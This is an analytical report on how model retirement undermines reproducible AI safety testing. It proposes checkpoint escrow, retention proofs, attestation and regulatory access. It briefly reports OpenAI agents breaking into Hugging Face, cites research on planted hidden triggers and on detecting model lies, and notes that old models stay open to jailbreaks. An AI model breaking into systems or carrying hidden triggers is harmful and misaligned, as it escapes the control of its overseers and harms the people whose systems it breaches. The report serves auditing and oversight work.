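| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised notice | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | At least 60 days | Advance notice of no fixed length |
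| Recent notice | 6 months for GPT-5 and o3, 3 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 60 to 62 days | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| Life of a pinned version | 12 to 30 months for language models now due to shut down | 12 to 15 months for models dated 2025 | 12 to 16 months for Gemini 1.0 to 2.0, less for some later ones |
| After retirement | Standard API refuses requests | Requests fail | Requests fail or go to a newer model |

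OpenAI promises the longest notice, at least six months for general models, but it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement that either applied. Ristea and Mavroudis tracked the backend fingerprints of four dated OpenAI models. Three of these will also be shut down on 14 January, so nobody will be able to repeat that part of the study.

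The notice Anthropic gives before retiring a model has shrunk to its minimum. Users of Claude Opus 3 had about six months to prepare and users of Claude Sonnet 3.7 had nearly four, but every retirement Anthropic has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model. For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, this date is exactly one year after release. Models can stay available after their date. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date in October 2026 and was still active in early December. For someone planning a study, this date may be more useful than the notice period because it is known from the day a model is released.

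Google's schedule is the hardest to plan around. *Gemini deprecations* lists only the earliest date on which each model might be retired, and Google gives the exact date later. Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November 2025 as its "state-of-the-art reasoning" model, announced its shutdown on 26 February 2026 and shut it down on 9 March, less than four months after the release. It then redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was a general release rather than a preview, eight weeks after releasing it.

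None of the three companies lists a standing exception for researchers. OpenAI says customers may sometimes be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and asks them to contact its sales team. This option helps large companies more than university groups.

On 18 September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. The forum post *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* reports that a new project received an error while Google's documentation still listed the model as available. The restriction is reasonable for businesses with working software, but it is bad for science because it can stop an independent team from checking a result that the original team can still repeat.

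### The Codex withdrawal of 2023

Researchers first met this problem on a large scale in March 2023. On Monday, March 20, OpenAI told users of Codex, a family of code-writing models (not the later coding tool of the same name), that it would end access that Thursday. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex and that independent researchers would no longer be able to check those results or build on them. The conclusions of some of those papers may not have depended on Codex.

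After the criticism, OpenAI offered to keep Codex available through its programme for researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan were not satisfied, because applicants could not tell who would qualify, how long approval would take or when access would end.

OpenAI now gives much longer notice before retiring a model, but this might not have helped Codex users. Codex was in a free beta, and under today's policy for preview models they would probably have had about two weeks' notice.

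### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models used significantly inside the company from then on, but it does not mention intermediate checkpoints or helpful-only versions. A helpful-only version might qualify if enough staff used it, but Anthropic has not promised to keep one just because a published test result depends on it.

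Anthropic's promise to keep model weights leaves out some of the most important evidence because it does not cover helpful-only snapshots. If a helpful-only snapshot produced the highest dangerous-capability score that Anthropic publishes for a model, the company could delete that snapshot's weights without breaking its promise.

Anthropic has promised to store retired models but has not committed to giving researchers access to them. It acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for "ongoing and comparative studies", and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but has set no date. The promise also covers only the weights. If Anthropic restored Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2030 without the original classifiers and system prompts, researchers could study the model's capabilities but could not fully reproduce a test of the product.

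Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and offered API access on request. Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process under the new commitments, which includes an interview with the model about its own retirement. Anthropic presents the decisions to keep it available as specific to Opus 3, a model that many users and researchers find particularly compelling. They set a precedent but do not give anyone a right to access other retired models.

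Neither OpenAI nor Google makes a comparable promise in its retirement policy. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians. He gave no terms, and the post covered only GPT-4.

### Why developers store models but stop serving them

Storing a model's files costs little, but to answer questions promptly, a provider must keep them loaded in the memory of expensive chips, even when few people are using the model. Many customers share that cost for a popular model, but an old model's chips may sit idle for most of the day. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

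Suppose an old model needs eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each. Running it all year would cost 8 × 3 × 8,760, or about $210,000. Running it for one weekend every three months would cost 8 × 3 × 192, or about $4,600, which is about 2% as much. A frontier model might need far more chips, but the ratio would stay the same.

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and Google gave capacity as its reason for restricting Gemini 2.5. In an email to customers, quoted in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI instead gave better reliability and a simpler choice of models as its reasons for a group of shutdowns in 2026.

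Keeping old models available also takes engineers' time, because providers keep changing their chips, compilers and serving software, and someone has to check that each old model still works after every change. New serving code caused the 2025 fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, for instance. A company that serves twenty old models could introduce such a fault in any of them, and fewer users would notice.

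Known safety faults are another reason to retire a model. An old model may be vulnerable to tricks that no longer work on its successors, and people who want harmful answers can use it instead if the provider leaves it open to everyone. This is a good reason to restrict access to the model but not to delete it, because researchers need it to study how the fault arose or whether the developer's tests should have caught it.

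### Ways to keep old models testable

Although customers choosing a product mostly do not need to test retired models, someone investigating harm that a model caused last year needs that model. Researchers who improve a benchmark also need old models, so that they can score them on the new scale and measure progress. And if nobody can check a developer's claims after about a year, the developer has less reason to worry that a later and better test will prove them wrong.

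Longer notice is the simplest remedy. It gives researchers time to finish a study, answer reviewers and save a large set of answers for later analysis. It doesn't help with questions that researchers first think of two years later. It is also fairly expensive. In the example above, extending the notice from two months to six would cost about $70,000, although paying customers would cover part of that.

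The same $70,000 in chip rental would cover running the old model for one weekend each quarter for about fifteen years. Each time, the provider would load the model, run the tests that researchers had submitted and unload it again. The rental figure excludes the engineers who would have to get the model working each time, and after a few years their time would probably cost more than the chips. Providers could reduce this work by storing the serving software with the weights, as long as they also kept hardware that could run it.

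Batch runs suit fixed lists of questions. The group testing M-1, for example, could submit its harmful requests in six languages and get a clear answer. Agentic tests would be harder because the model has to respond to the results of each step, so evaluators would need a live connection during the weekend. Red-teaming would be hardest because people look for weaknesses by trying something, seeing what happens and trying again, and they would have to wait three months to pursue a promising idea that came up late on Sunday.

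Research-only access would solve that problem by keeping a few slow servers running for approved users. It also addresses the safety objection better than public access does. Deciding who gets in is difficult, as the Codex episode showed. If the developer selects the users, it can turn away the critics most likely to find something wrong, and if it admits only previous users, as Google did with Gemini 2.5, it excludes new teams. A fair programme would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a guaranteed period of access. For most retired models, quarterly batch runs with an option to apply for longer access look like the best value, because the provider would pay for continuous service only when a study needed it.

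Open-weight models avoid most of the problems of retirement, because anyone can keep the files and check them against a published hash. When Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, people who had their own copy could keep using it. People who run their own copy have to pay for the chips, which is easy for a small model and hard for a very large one, and keep a record of the software and settings they used.

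A developer can also publish a model's weights once the model is no longer commercially important. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after it had released newer models. Anyone can then check capability results without further work by the company. But publication cannot be undone, and people who download the weights can remove the safety training and run the model without filters. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity, publication would be dangerous until defences had improved enough to make its attacks harmless.

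## Keeping tested checkpoints in escrow

A developer that considers an old model too dangerous to publish and too expensive to serve can still keep its files, so that someone can rerun the tests later under conditions set in advance. Escrow could also cover models that retirement policies miss because they never had a public name, such as near-final checkpoints and helpful-only versions that produced published results. No error message alerts outsiders when a developer deletes one of these models, so the developer would have to set the files aside when it runs the test.

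### What a faithful rerun needs

The weights are by far the largest part of the package, but a rerun also needs the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. With a different tokenizer, the same question would reach the model as different numbers, and the answer could be nonsense.

The developer must also keep the rest of the configuration, including any collection of documents that the model searches. For some products, this includes other models. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, passes some blocked requests to other models, so a complete copy would include three sets of weights.

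The test harness is the program that gives the model questions, runs any tools it calls and scores its answers. Agentic tests also need the simulated computers that the model worked on. Many harnesses use a second language model as the grader, and if it is hosted, its provider may change or retire it too. The package should therefore include the grader or, if that isn't possible, the original transcripts, so that people can grade them again.

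Finally, someone has to keep the inference code and a record of the type and number of chips, the numerical precision, and the versions of the compiler and other software. For example, the weights alone would not be enough to reproduce the answers Claude Haiku 3.5 gave in 2025 while a compiler fault affected it.

Rerunning a refusal test requires all of this, but rerunning a capability test on a helpful-only model doesn't require the public product's filters.

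The developer can make a manifest, which is a list of all the files with a hash for each, and then hash the manifest itself. The resulting short string identifies the whole configuration. If the developer later changes a classifier, the manifest's hash changes but the hash of the weights stays the same, so an outsider who has the old and new manifests can see which part changed.

### Who has proposed it

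Few proposals seem to deal specifically with keeping tested checkpoints. The closest is *Safety cases we can check together*, an online post by one of the people who set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center. In the first of its three steps, the developer publishes a hash as part of each deployed model's name. Next, it records the tests for the system card inside secure hardware, with complete transcripts. Finally, it puts a file identical to the deployed system into escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for revealing it, for example once public models are stronger on every risk the developer tracks.

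This would settle whether the product matched its system card, but it covers only the deployed system. The near-final checkpoint of o3-mini, which produced several results in OpenAI's card, would not be in escrow.

*AI Regulation*, Avin's blueprint for national rules, gives more attention to checkpoints. In it, a developer training larger models submits checkpoints to outside evaluators and logs them with a national regulator. If an audit some years after release finds the model dangerous, a national body or an international consortium takes it over and operates it safely. Avin does not say that anyone should keep the earlier checkpoints, and a log entry does not let anyone run them.

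Other people use "escrow" for an arrangement in which a trusted company receives the developer's model and the evaluator's secret questions, runs the test, reports the result and deletes both, leaving nothing to rerun. This protects each side's secrets from the other. It also requires moving a huge model from the developer's custom servers to somebody else's, which is hard enough that some people would rather leave the model where it is.

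Supporters of "proof of retention", an idea from August 2026, want developers to keep retired models themselves and regularly prove that they still have them. They focused mainly on how future AI models could come to trust their developers, but the method would work equally well for a checkpoint that someone may want to retest.

### Four ways to hold the file

The main choice is who has the file and where the rerun takes place.

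| Design | What it proves | Who can rerun the test | New copies | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the file and publishes its hash | A file produced later is the one the developer hashed | Anyone the developer admits | None | The developer deletes the file or refuses access |
| Private custodian holds a copy | A file with that hash exists outside the developer's control | People who meet the contract's terms | At least one | Theft, or a custodian that favours the developer paying it |
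| Public body holds a copy | A file with that hash exists outside the developer's control | The body's staff and testers it approves | At least one | Theft, or a lack of chips and engineers to run the model |
| File stays in a secure enclave where approved tests run | A particular file produced a particular result | Anyone whose test wins approval | None outside the developer's site | A flaw in the chip, or an approver that rejects awkward tests |

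Letting the developer hold the file costs least, and it would catch a developer that later produced the wrong model. It works least well when the developer has something to hide, because the developer can decline to produce anything.

A private custodian paid by developers would have a reason to keep them happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same problem with auditors and calls for urgent work on payment models that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A public body would not need developers' fees, but it would need a budget for computing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats computing power and the number of queries as resources that matter alongside access to the model. It found that for estimating how differently a model treats two groups, more queries and a larger analysis program helped more than access to the model's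 internals. A custodian that could store a model but run it for only an hour would be of little use for that kind of test.

*If you can't trust then verify*, another online post, describes a setup close to the enclave design. An inspector picks an output by its hash and asks to audit it. The operator sends the input file and the weights to a secure room inside its own data centre, where the inspector's computer repeats the calculation. Only optical lines run in and out of the room. The setup is meant for thousands of audits a day on a model in current use, but a developer could send a stored checkpoint to the same room.

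### One protocol from test to deletion

Suppose the developer of the invented model M-1, whose system card reported that it refused 98% of harmful requests, had put the tested version into escrow. It might have worked like this:

1. On the day of the test, the developer hashes every file and gives the evaluator the manifest's hash before it sees the questions. It can no longer choose a version to suit them.
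2. The evaluator acts as a witness. It checks that the files loaded on the server match the manifest, runs the test and signs a statement with the manifest's hash, the date, the test version and the score. It also sends some secret prompts and records the answers and token probabilities.
3. The developer encrypts and stores the files, and proves every three months that it still has them.
4. A contract lists the grounds for a rerun, such as a serious incident or a conflicting result like the university group's 91%. A panel that the developer does not control has 30 days to decide on each request.
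5. If the panel agrees, engineers load the files, check the hashes and send the secret prompts. Once the answers match the evaluator's records, they rerun the developer's test and then the university's.
6. After five years the developer may delete the files, unless a dispute is still open. The hashes, the signed statement and the transcripts stay on record.

The order of the first two steps matters. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses the same order to audit companies that fine-tune models for clients. The company seals its training records before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to recompute. Sealing stops the company from editing its records later, but as Xia and colleagues point out, it does not make the records true. A valid hash shows that a file has not changed since somebody hashed it, but not that the file was ever the model that was tested.

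Supporters of proof of retention admit a version of this problem, in which a developer registers a file full of zeros and keeps it for decades. The witness deals with that, because a file of zeros cannot produce answers to questions. A developer might more plausibly register the weights of a milder model while serving the real one. The evaluator's check of the server would make this harder, and the secret prompts would probably expose it at a rerun. But most checkpoints would never be rerun, so a careful contract would require reruns of a few chosen at random.

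The two sides also need to agree on what counts as the same result. If both runs use 1,000 requests and the answers are independent, chance alone gives the difference between two scores of about 98% a standard error of

√(2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0063

or 0.63 percentage points. Differences of up to about 1.2 points would therefore be unremarkable. A rerun score of 97.5% would support the system card, while a score of 91% would contradict it.

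The deletion date limits how long the files are exposed to theft, but nobody can prove that the files were deleted, because a hash cannot show that no other copy exists.

### Proving that a file still exists

The third step of the protocol uses a proof of retrievability. The checker has to ask for something that the developer can't work out in advance. If the checker only asked the developer to hash the whole file again, the developer could have saved the old hash and deleted the file.

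In a basic version, the developer divides the file into small blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. The developer registers the root. At each check, the checker picks some blocks at random, and the developer sends them with the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. If the result matches the registered root, the blocks are genuine.

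A few hundred blocks are enough to detect a substantial loss. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing and the checker asks for *c* of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing block is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*

If 1% of the file is missing, a check that requests 460 blocks has a 99% chance of detecting the loss. If only one block in 500 million were missing, the check would almost certainly pass, yet that one lost block might make a compressed or encrypted file unreadable. Full versions of the method therefore store redundant data that the developer can use to rebuild small losses.

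The check needs very little data. A 2-terabyte file has 500 million blocks of 4 kilobytes, but the 460 blocks and their neighbouring hashes total about 2.3 megabytes. Computing the original hashes takes about half an hour at a gigabyte per second.

In this basic version, the checker sees a few blocks of the weights. The developer can prevent this by encrypting the file first, but must then also keep the key. More elaborate versions combine the blocks mathematically so that the proof reveals nothing about them.

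Proof of retention carries less risk of theft than escrow, because nobody makes a new copy. But its supporters are wrong to call it strictly safer, because it is no safer against the other dangers that escrow guards against. If the developer goes bankrupt, deletes the file or refuses a rerun, the proofs may stop, but by then it is too late for anyone else to save the checkpoint. A developer could also send valid proofs for thirty years without ever letting anyone run the model.

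### Attestation by hardware

An evaluator who watches a test has to trust what the server displays. With hardware attestation, a chip does part of the checking instead. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The chip hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. An auditor can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

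In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype for safety tests. The developer loads its encrypted weights into the enclave and the auditor loads its encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident, to show that the model driving the car was the one that had passed its audit. The method would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

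The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens in the enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU without one. They give an overhead of 21.7 times, but their prices show that this is the cost of using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, before adding the enclave. At the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens a second, a million tokens would take more than six days, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

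The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, had to be compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit into the enclave's memory. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one on the GPU scored 58.9%, partly because of other differences in the set-up. The enclave correctly certified the compressed model's score, but a user of the full version would get a stronger model. At the time, GPU enclaves also could not span several GPUs, which a frontier model would require.

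Ristea and Mavroudis add that someone has to set up the enclaves and manage the keys, and that AI companies do not yet have the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the method fails if the developer controls the whole attestation system. A genuine signature does not show that the test was good. If M-1's grader had scored evasive half-answers as refusals, the enclave would have signed the wrong score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes the same point about public funding: attestation can show that an agency used the model it declared, but not that the model made a good decision.

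Escrow also has to remain reliable if researchers later find flaws in it. If someone breaks a type of enclave in 2029, a statement from that enclave dated 2026 becomes easy to forge. A copy of the statement added to a public log in 2026 would still be good evidence, because a forger could not have put it there before the break.

### Proof by mathematics

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a hash of its model's weights, or a similar commitment. It can then prove that those weights produced a certain output from a certain input, without revealing the weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through an example in which a bank proves to an auditor that its credit scores came from the approved model.

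*Safety cases we can check together* suggests using these proofs while a checkpoint is still too sensitive to release. A developer could answer a researcher's new question about a stored model and prove that the answer was genuine, but the researcher would have to share the question with the developer.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own, and there does not yet seem to be an estimate of the computation needed to prove a whole safety test on a frontier model. If a proof took 100 times as long as the test, proving a one-hour test would take about four days. If it took 1,000 times as long, it would take about six weeks.

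Developers could reduce the work by proving only some answers. Suppose the developer commits to all 1,000 of M-1's answers, and the auditor then picks 50 at random for proof. If the developer had faked 5% of the answers, the auditor would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one fake. The auditor would probably miss two or three fakes, but so few would hardly change the score.

### What storage costs

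A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up 2 terabytes per checkpoint. Ten checkpoints would take up 20 terabytes.

For a price, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, budget $1,813 to host a model with 8 billion weights on Amazon's cloud for three years, including 20 terabytes of downloads. Their total fits a rate of $0.023 per gigabyte per month for storage and $0.09 per gigabyte for downloads, if the file is 16 gigabytes. At that storage rate, the ten checkpoints would cost

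20,000 × $0.023 × 12 = $5,520 a year

Storing one copy for a year would cost $5,520, which would rent the eight chips in the earlier example of a retired model for less than ten days. Five years of storage would cost $27,600, and thirty years $165,600. Keeping a second copy in another place would double these costs.

Supporters of proof of retention estimate that storing one model of several terabytes for thirty years, with redundancy, would cost about $10,000, so ten would cost about $100,000. At the rate above, a single 2-terabyte checkpoint would cost $16,560 over the same period before any backup. The lower estimate may assume cheaper archive storage, which takes longer to retrieve files but would suit a checkpoint that people seldom use. Even at the higher rate, storing two copies of ten 2-terabyte checkpoints for thirty years would cost $331,200, about a third of 1% of the cost of a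 $100 million training run.

These figures cover only what is needed to rerun a test. To resume or replay training, a developer would also have to keep the optimizer's state, the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator. A common optimizer keeps two running averages per weight, which it uses to decide how to change that weight. At four bytes each, these averages would add 16 terabytes to every checkpoint, making it nine times as large.

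### The case for escrow and its weak points

Low cost is not a sufficient reason to keep something dangerous. The argument for escrow depends on five premises:

1. Some questions about a model still matter after people can no longer use it.
2. Saved transcripts and newer models can't answer all of them.
3. A stored checkpoint will still behave like the original years later.
4. The developer can tell which checkpoints to keep.
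5. The stored copies will not create more danger than they help to investigate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives some reason to doubt the first. It argues that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change, which can happen within days or weeks. If a result about M-1 has lapsed because nobody uses M-1 now, confirming it won't help today's customers. But a rerun can still show whether the developer's claim was true when people relied on it. That matters to someone harmed by the model and to anyone deciding how much to trust the developer's next system card. It matters much less for a routine benchmark score that nobody has disputed, which is a good reason to set deletion dates.

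The investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that investigators can badly need access to the model itself. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved. The incident was only weeks old, so the obstacle was permission rather than a missing checkpoint. Storing a checkpoint would have helped only if OpenAI had already agreed to give outside investigators the right to run it after an incident of this kind.

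Transcripts can't show how a model would have acted in other circumstances, and they may not be enough to detect deception. Goyal and colleagues trained small programs to recognise lies by four open-weight language models. Access to some of the models' hidden layers was crucial to the programs' performance, but further layers added little, and more access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Transcripts don't include this internal information, so a later investigator can get it only by running the model again.

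The third premise is hardest to meet if "behave like the original" means producing identical output. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their replay requires a compatible GPU and software environment, and compatible chips will become scarce. Xia and colleagues also mention Hawkeye, a 2026 method that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's GPUs on an ordinary processor. Hawkeye may be too slow for a whole frontier test, but it could help settle a dispute over a few answers.

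Most safety claims are about rates, so a rerun only needs to give the same score within the margin expected from chance. When engineers move a stored model to new chips, they can run the same prompts on the old and new hardware and record any difference. They have to do this while the old hardware still works. A custodian that stored the files in 2026 and first tried to load them in 2036 might be unable to run the model.

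The fourth premise is a problem because developers test many checkpoints and may not yet know which results they will publish. If they chose what to keep afterwards, they could discard checkpoints with embarrassing results. They could instead hash every checkpoint when they test it and keep them all until release. After release, they would keep the release candidate and any version that produced a published result or informed a decision to release. This would include the helpful-only version with the highest dangerous-capability score, which Anthropic's preservation promise does not cover.

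The hashes of the other checkpoints would cost almost nothing to keep and would still be useful after the files were gone. If each new log entry includes the hash of the previous one, the developer can't quietly remove an entry later. Readers would then know how many versions the developer tested before one passed, provided it logged them all. That number would have helped people judge Meta's score on LMArena.

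Theft is the most serious objection, because the helpful-only checkpoints that outsiders have most trouble reaching are also the most useful to a criminal. Every new copy gives thieves another target, and a custodian with files from several developers would be an especially attractive one. Encryption reduces the risk if nobody holds the whole key. The developer, the evaluator and three other parties could each hold one share, with any three enough to open the file. A thief who took the custodian's disks would get nothing readable, and neither the developer nor the custodian could block a rerun alone. But decrypting the weights to run a test exposes them again, and if three of the five parties lose their shares, the checkpoint is gone.

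The danger from theft also decreases over time, at least in cybersecurity, where open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months. Once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, a criminal gains little by stealing the old checkpoint. *Safety cases we can check together* bases its reveal schedule on the same reasoning.

Trade secrets are easier to protect than the weights as a whole. The rerun can take place on the developer's premises, and many tests need only the model's answers to questions. This arrangement would not satisfy an evaluator who suspects the developer of substituting answers. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on 1,500 small classifiers, access to hidden layers was decisive in determining whether the developer had reported the model's real response or its response to a different input. An enclave would address both concerns, if developers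 could run frontier models in one at a reasonable price.

For most checkpoints, the best starting point seems to be for the developer to keep the file, with a witnessed hash, regular proofs and a contract for reruns. This creates no new target for thieves and costs little. An encrypted copy outside the company is worth the extra risk only for the few versions behind a major release decision, where refusing a rerun would do the most damage.

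### Registries and small public models

A model registry requires less of developers than escrow. *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposes that national governments keep a confidential database of frontier models. Before deployment, developers would report each model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security, and the methods and results of any evaluations. They would review the entry twice a year, and a developer that failed to comply would pay a fine based on its annual turnover.

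A regulator could use a registry to see which tests a developer had run, but the proposed entries include neither the weights nor a hash of them, so nobody could use it years later to check whether a file was the one tested. McKernon and colleagues would also let developers maintain entries for only the most capable models in a family, so a weaker checkpoint that produced a published score might never be listed. Adding a hash for every tested version would fix much of this with little extra work. The registry could then serve as the public log for an escrow scheme, though it still couldn't be used to run the models.

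Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian propose a public substitute for the model instead. Within one to three months of releasing a frontier model, a developer would publish an "analog", a small model trained on the same data and then taught to imitate the large one. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759. That is probably too low if the developer trains it on all the frontier model's data, since the budget allows only 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training. An analog of the two-trillion-weight model above would also have to be larger, with 10 to 100 billion weights.

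The main evidence for the idea concerns steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal state that change its behaviour. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger in models and found a vector that suppressed it in a model with half a billion weights. After they translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time in those models, down from nearly 100%. In another experiment, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion weights worked in a model with 8 billion.

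These larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, but a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The experiments also show that a repair can transfer, but they don't show that a test score does. If M-1's analog refused 95% of harmful requests, nobody could infer whether M-1 refused 98% or 91%. And a model with 1% as many weights would probably fail at the hardest dangerous tasks even if the original could do them, which is partly why it would be safe to publish.

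Analogs would be more useful combined with escrow. Researchers could spend months building and debugging a new test on the small public model, and then need only a few days with the stored checkpoint to run it.

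## Regulators' rights to reach the tested model

Unlike an escrow contract, a law can bind developers that don't agree to it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had detailed rules for demanding access to general-purpose AI models, including their weights. Three American states have also passed laws on frontier models, but these mostly require documents. Whether a regulator can access the version behind a published result depends on the powers the law gives it.

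### Four powers

Suppose a regulator is looking into the invented model M-1, whose system card reported that it refused 98% of harmful requests.

A regulator with only the power to demand documents could get the developer's test plan, scores and transcripts and check the grading, but it couldn't give the tested model new prompts.

A regulator with the power to query a model could send its own requests. But if the developer could choose which model answered them, the regulator would probably get the current public M-1 and find a refusal rate of 91%, as the university group did.

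A regulator with the power to obtain a particular version of a model could specify the checkpoint and configuration that produced the developer's 98% result and rerun the test. This power would not help if the developer had deleted the checkpoint a month earlier.

To prevent this, regulators would need the power to require developers to keep tested versions, and that duty would have to apply before anyone knew which results people would dispute. The EU has the first three powers, but no law in force in the EU or the three states seems to include this fourth one.

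### What the European Commission can demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, gives two grounds for doing so. The AI Office may check whether a company is meeting its obligations if the information it has already requested is not enough. It may also investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before either kind of evaluation.

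A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Under Article 101, the fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 describes the access only briefly, as APIs or other suitable technical means, including source code. Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, letting the European Commission request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access can include, but is not limited to, everything the developer's employees can reach.

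Employee-level access could solve much of the problem of reaching tested versions. A developer's staff, unlike public API users, may be able to open old checkpoints and helpful-only versions and look up which one produced a given score. An examiner with access to the servers could also hash the weights in use and compare that with the tested checkpoint's hash, though the regulation does not require the developer to have recorded that hash.

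The Commission can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for a proper test. It may also require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions.

Outside researchers cannot use Article 92 themselves. They can take part only if the Commission appoints them as independent experts, usually after a public call or from a standing list. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months and check that the expert has adequate security. The developer can object if it thinks the expert fails to meet the Act's criteria.

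The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has used the power since. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to announce a request, so an evaluation could be under way without the public knowing.

### How the Code of Practice treats different versions

Developers can also show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, and the Commission's powers under Article 92 apply whether or not a company has signed.

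The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) deals with versions more carefully than most rules do. It defines "model" to include all the versions that together create the model's systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. A company therefore can't assess only the public product and leave out the helpful-only version of the same model.

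It is less clear whether the definition covers an earlier checkpoint. The list is not exhaustive, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. But the definition is based on systemic risk, and a near-final checkpoint that nobody uses and that is weaker than the released model adds little to that risk, even if it produced half the scores in the system card.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should receive, where appropriate, the model's internal states, the raw scores behind its choice of words, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, and teams should have enough computing power to repeat them. Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators, so the Code can provide for the deepest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

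Under the Code, a company must provide a helpful-only version "if it exists", so a company that never makes one, or deletes it after its own tests, has nothing to share. A company doesn't need external evaluators for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can go ahead without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

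After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces and the version of it with the fewest safeguards. They must publish suitable criteria for choosing evaluators. They normally can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. This limit is better for evaluators than the terms for GPT-5, under which accounts of pre-release work needed OpenAI's approval.

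But this duty is part of what the Code calls post-market monitoring, which ends when the company retires the model. Researchers who think of a better test two years later could not claim access under this measure.

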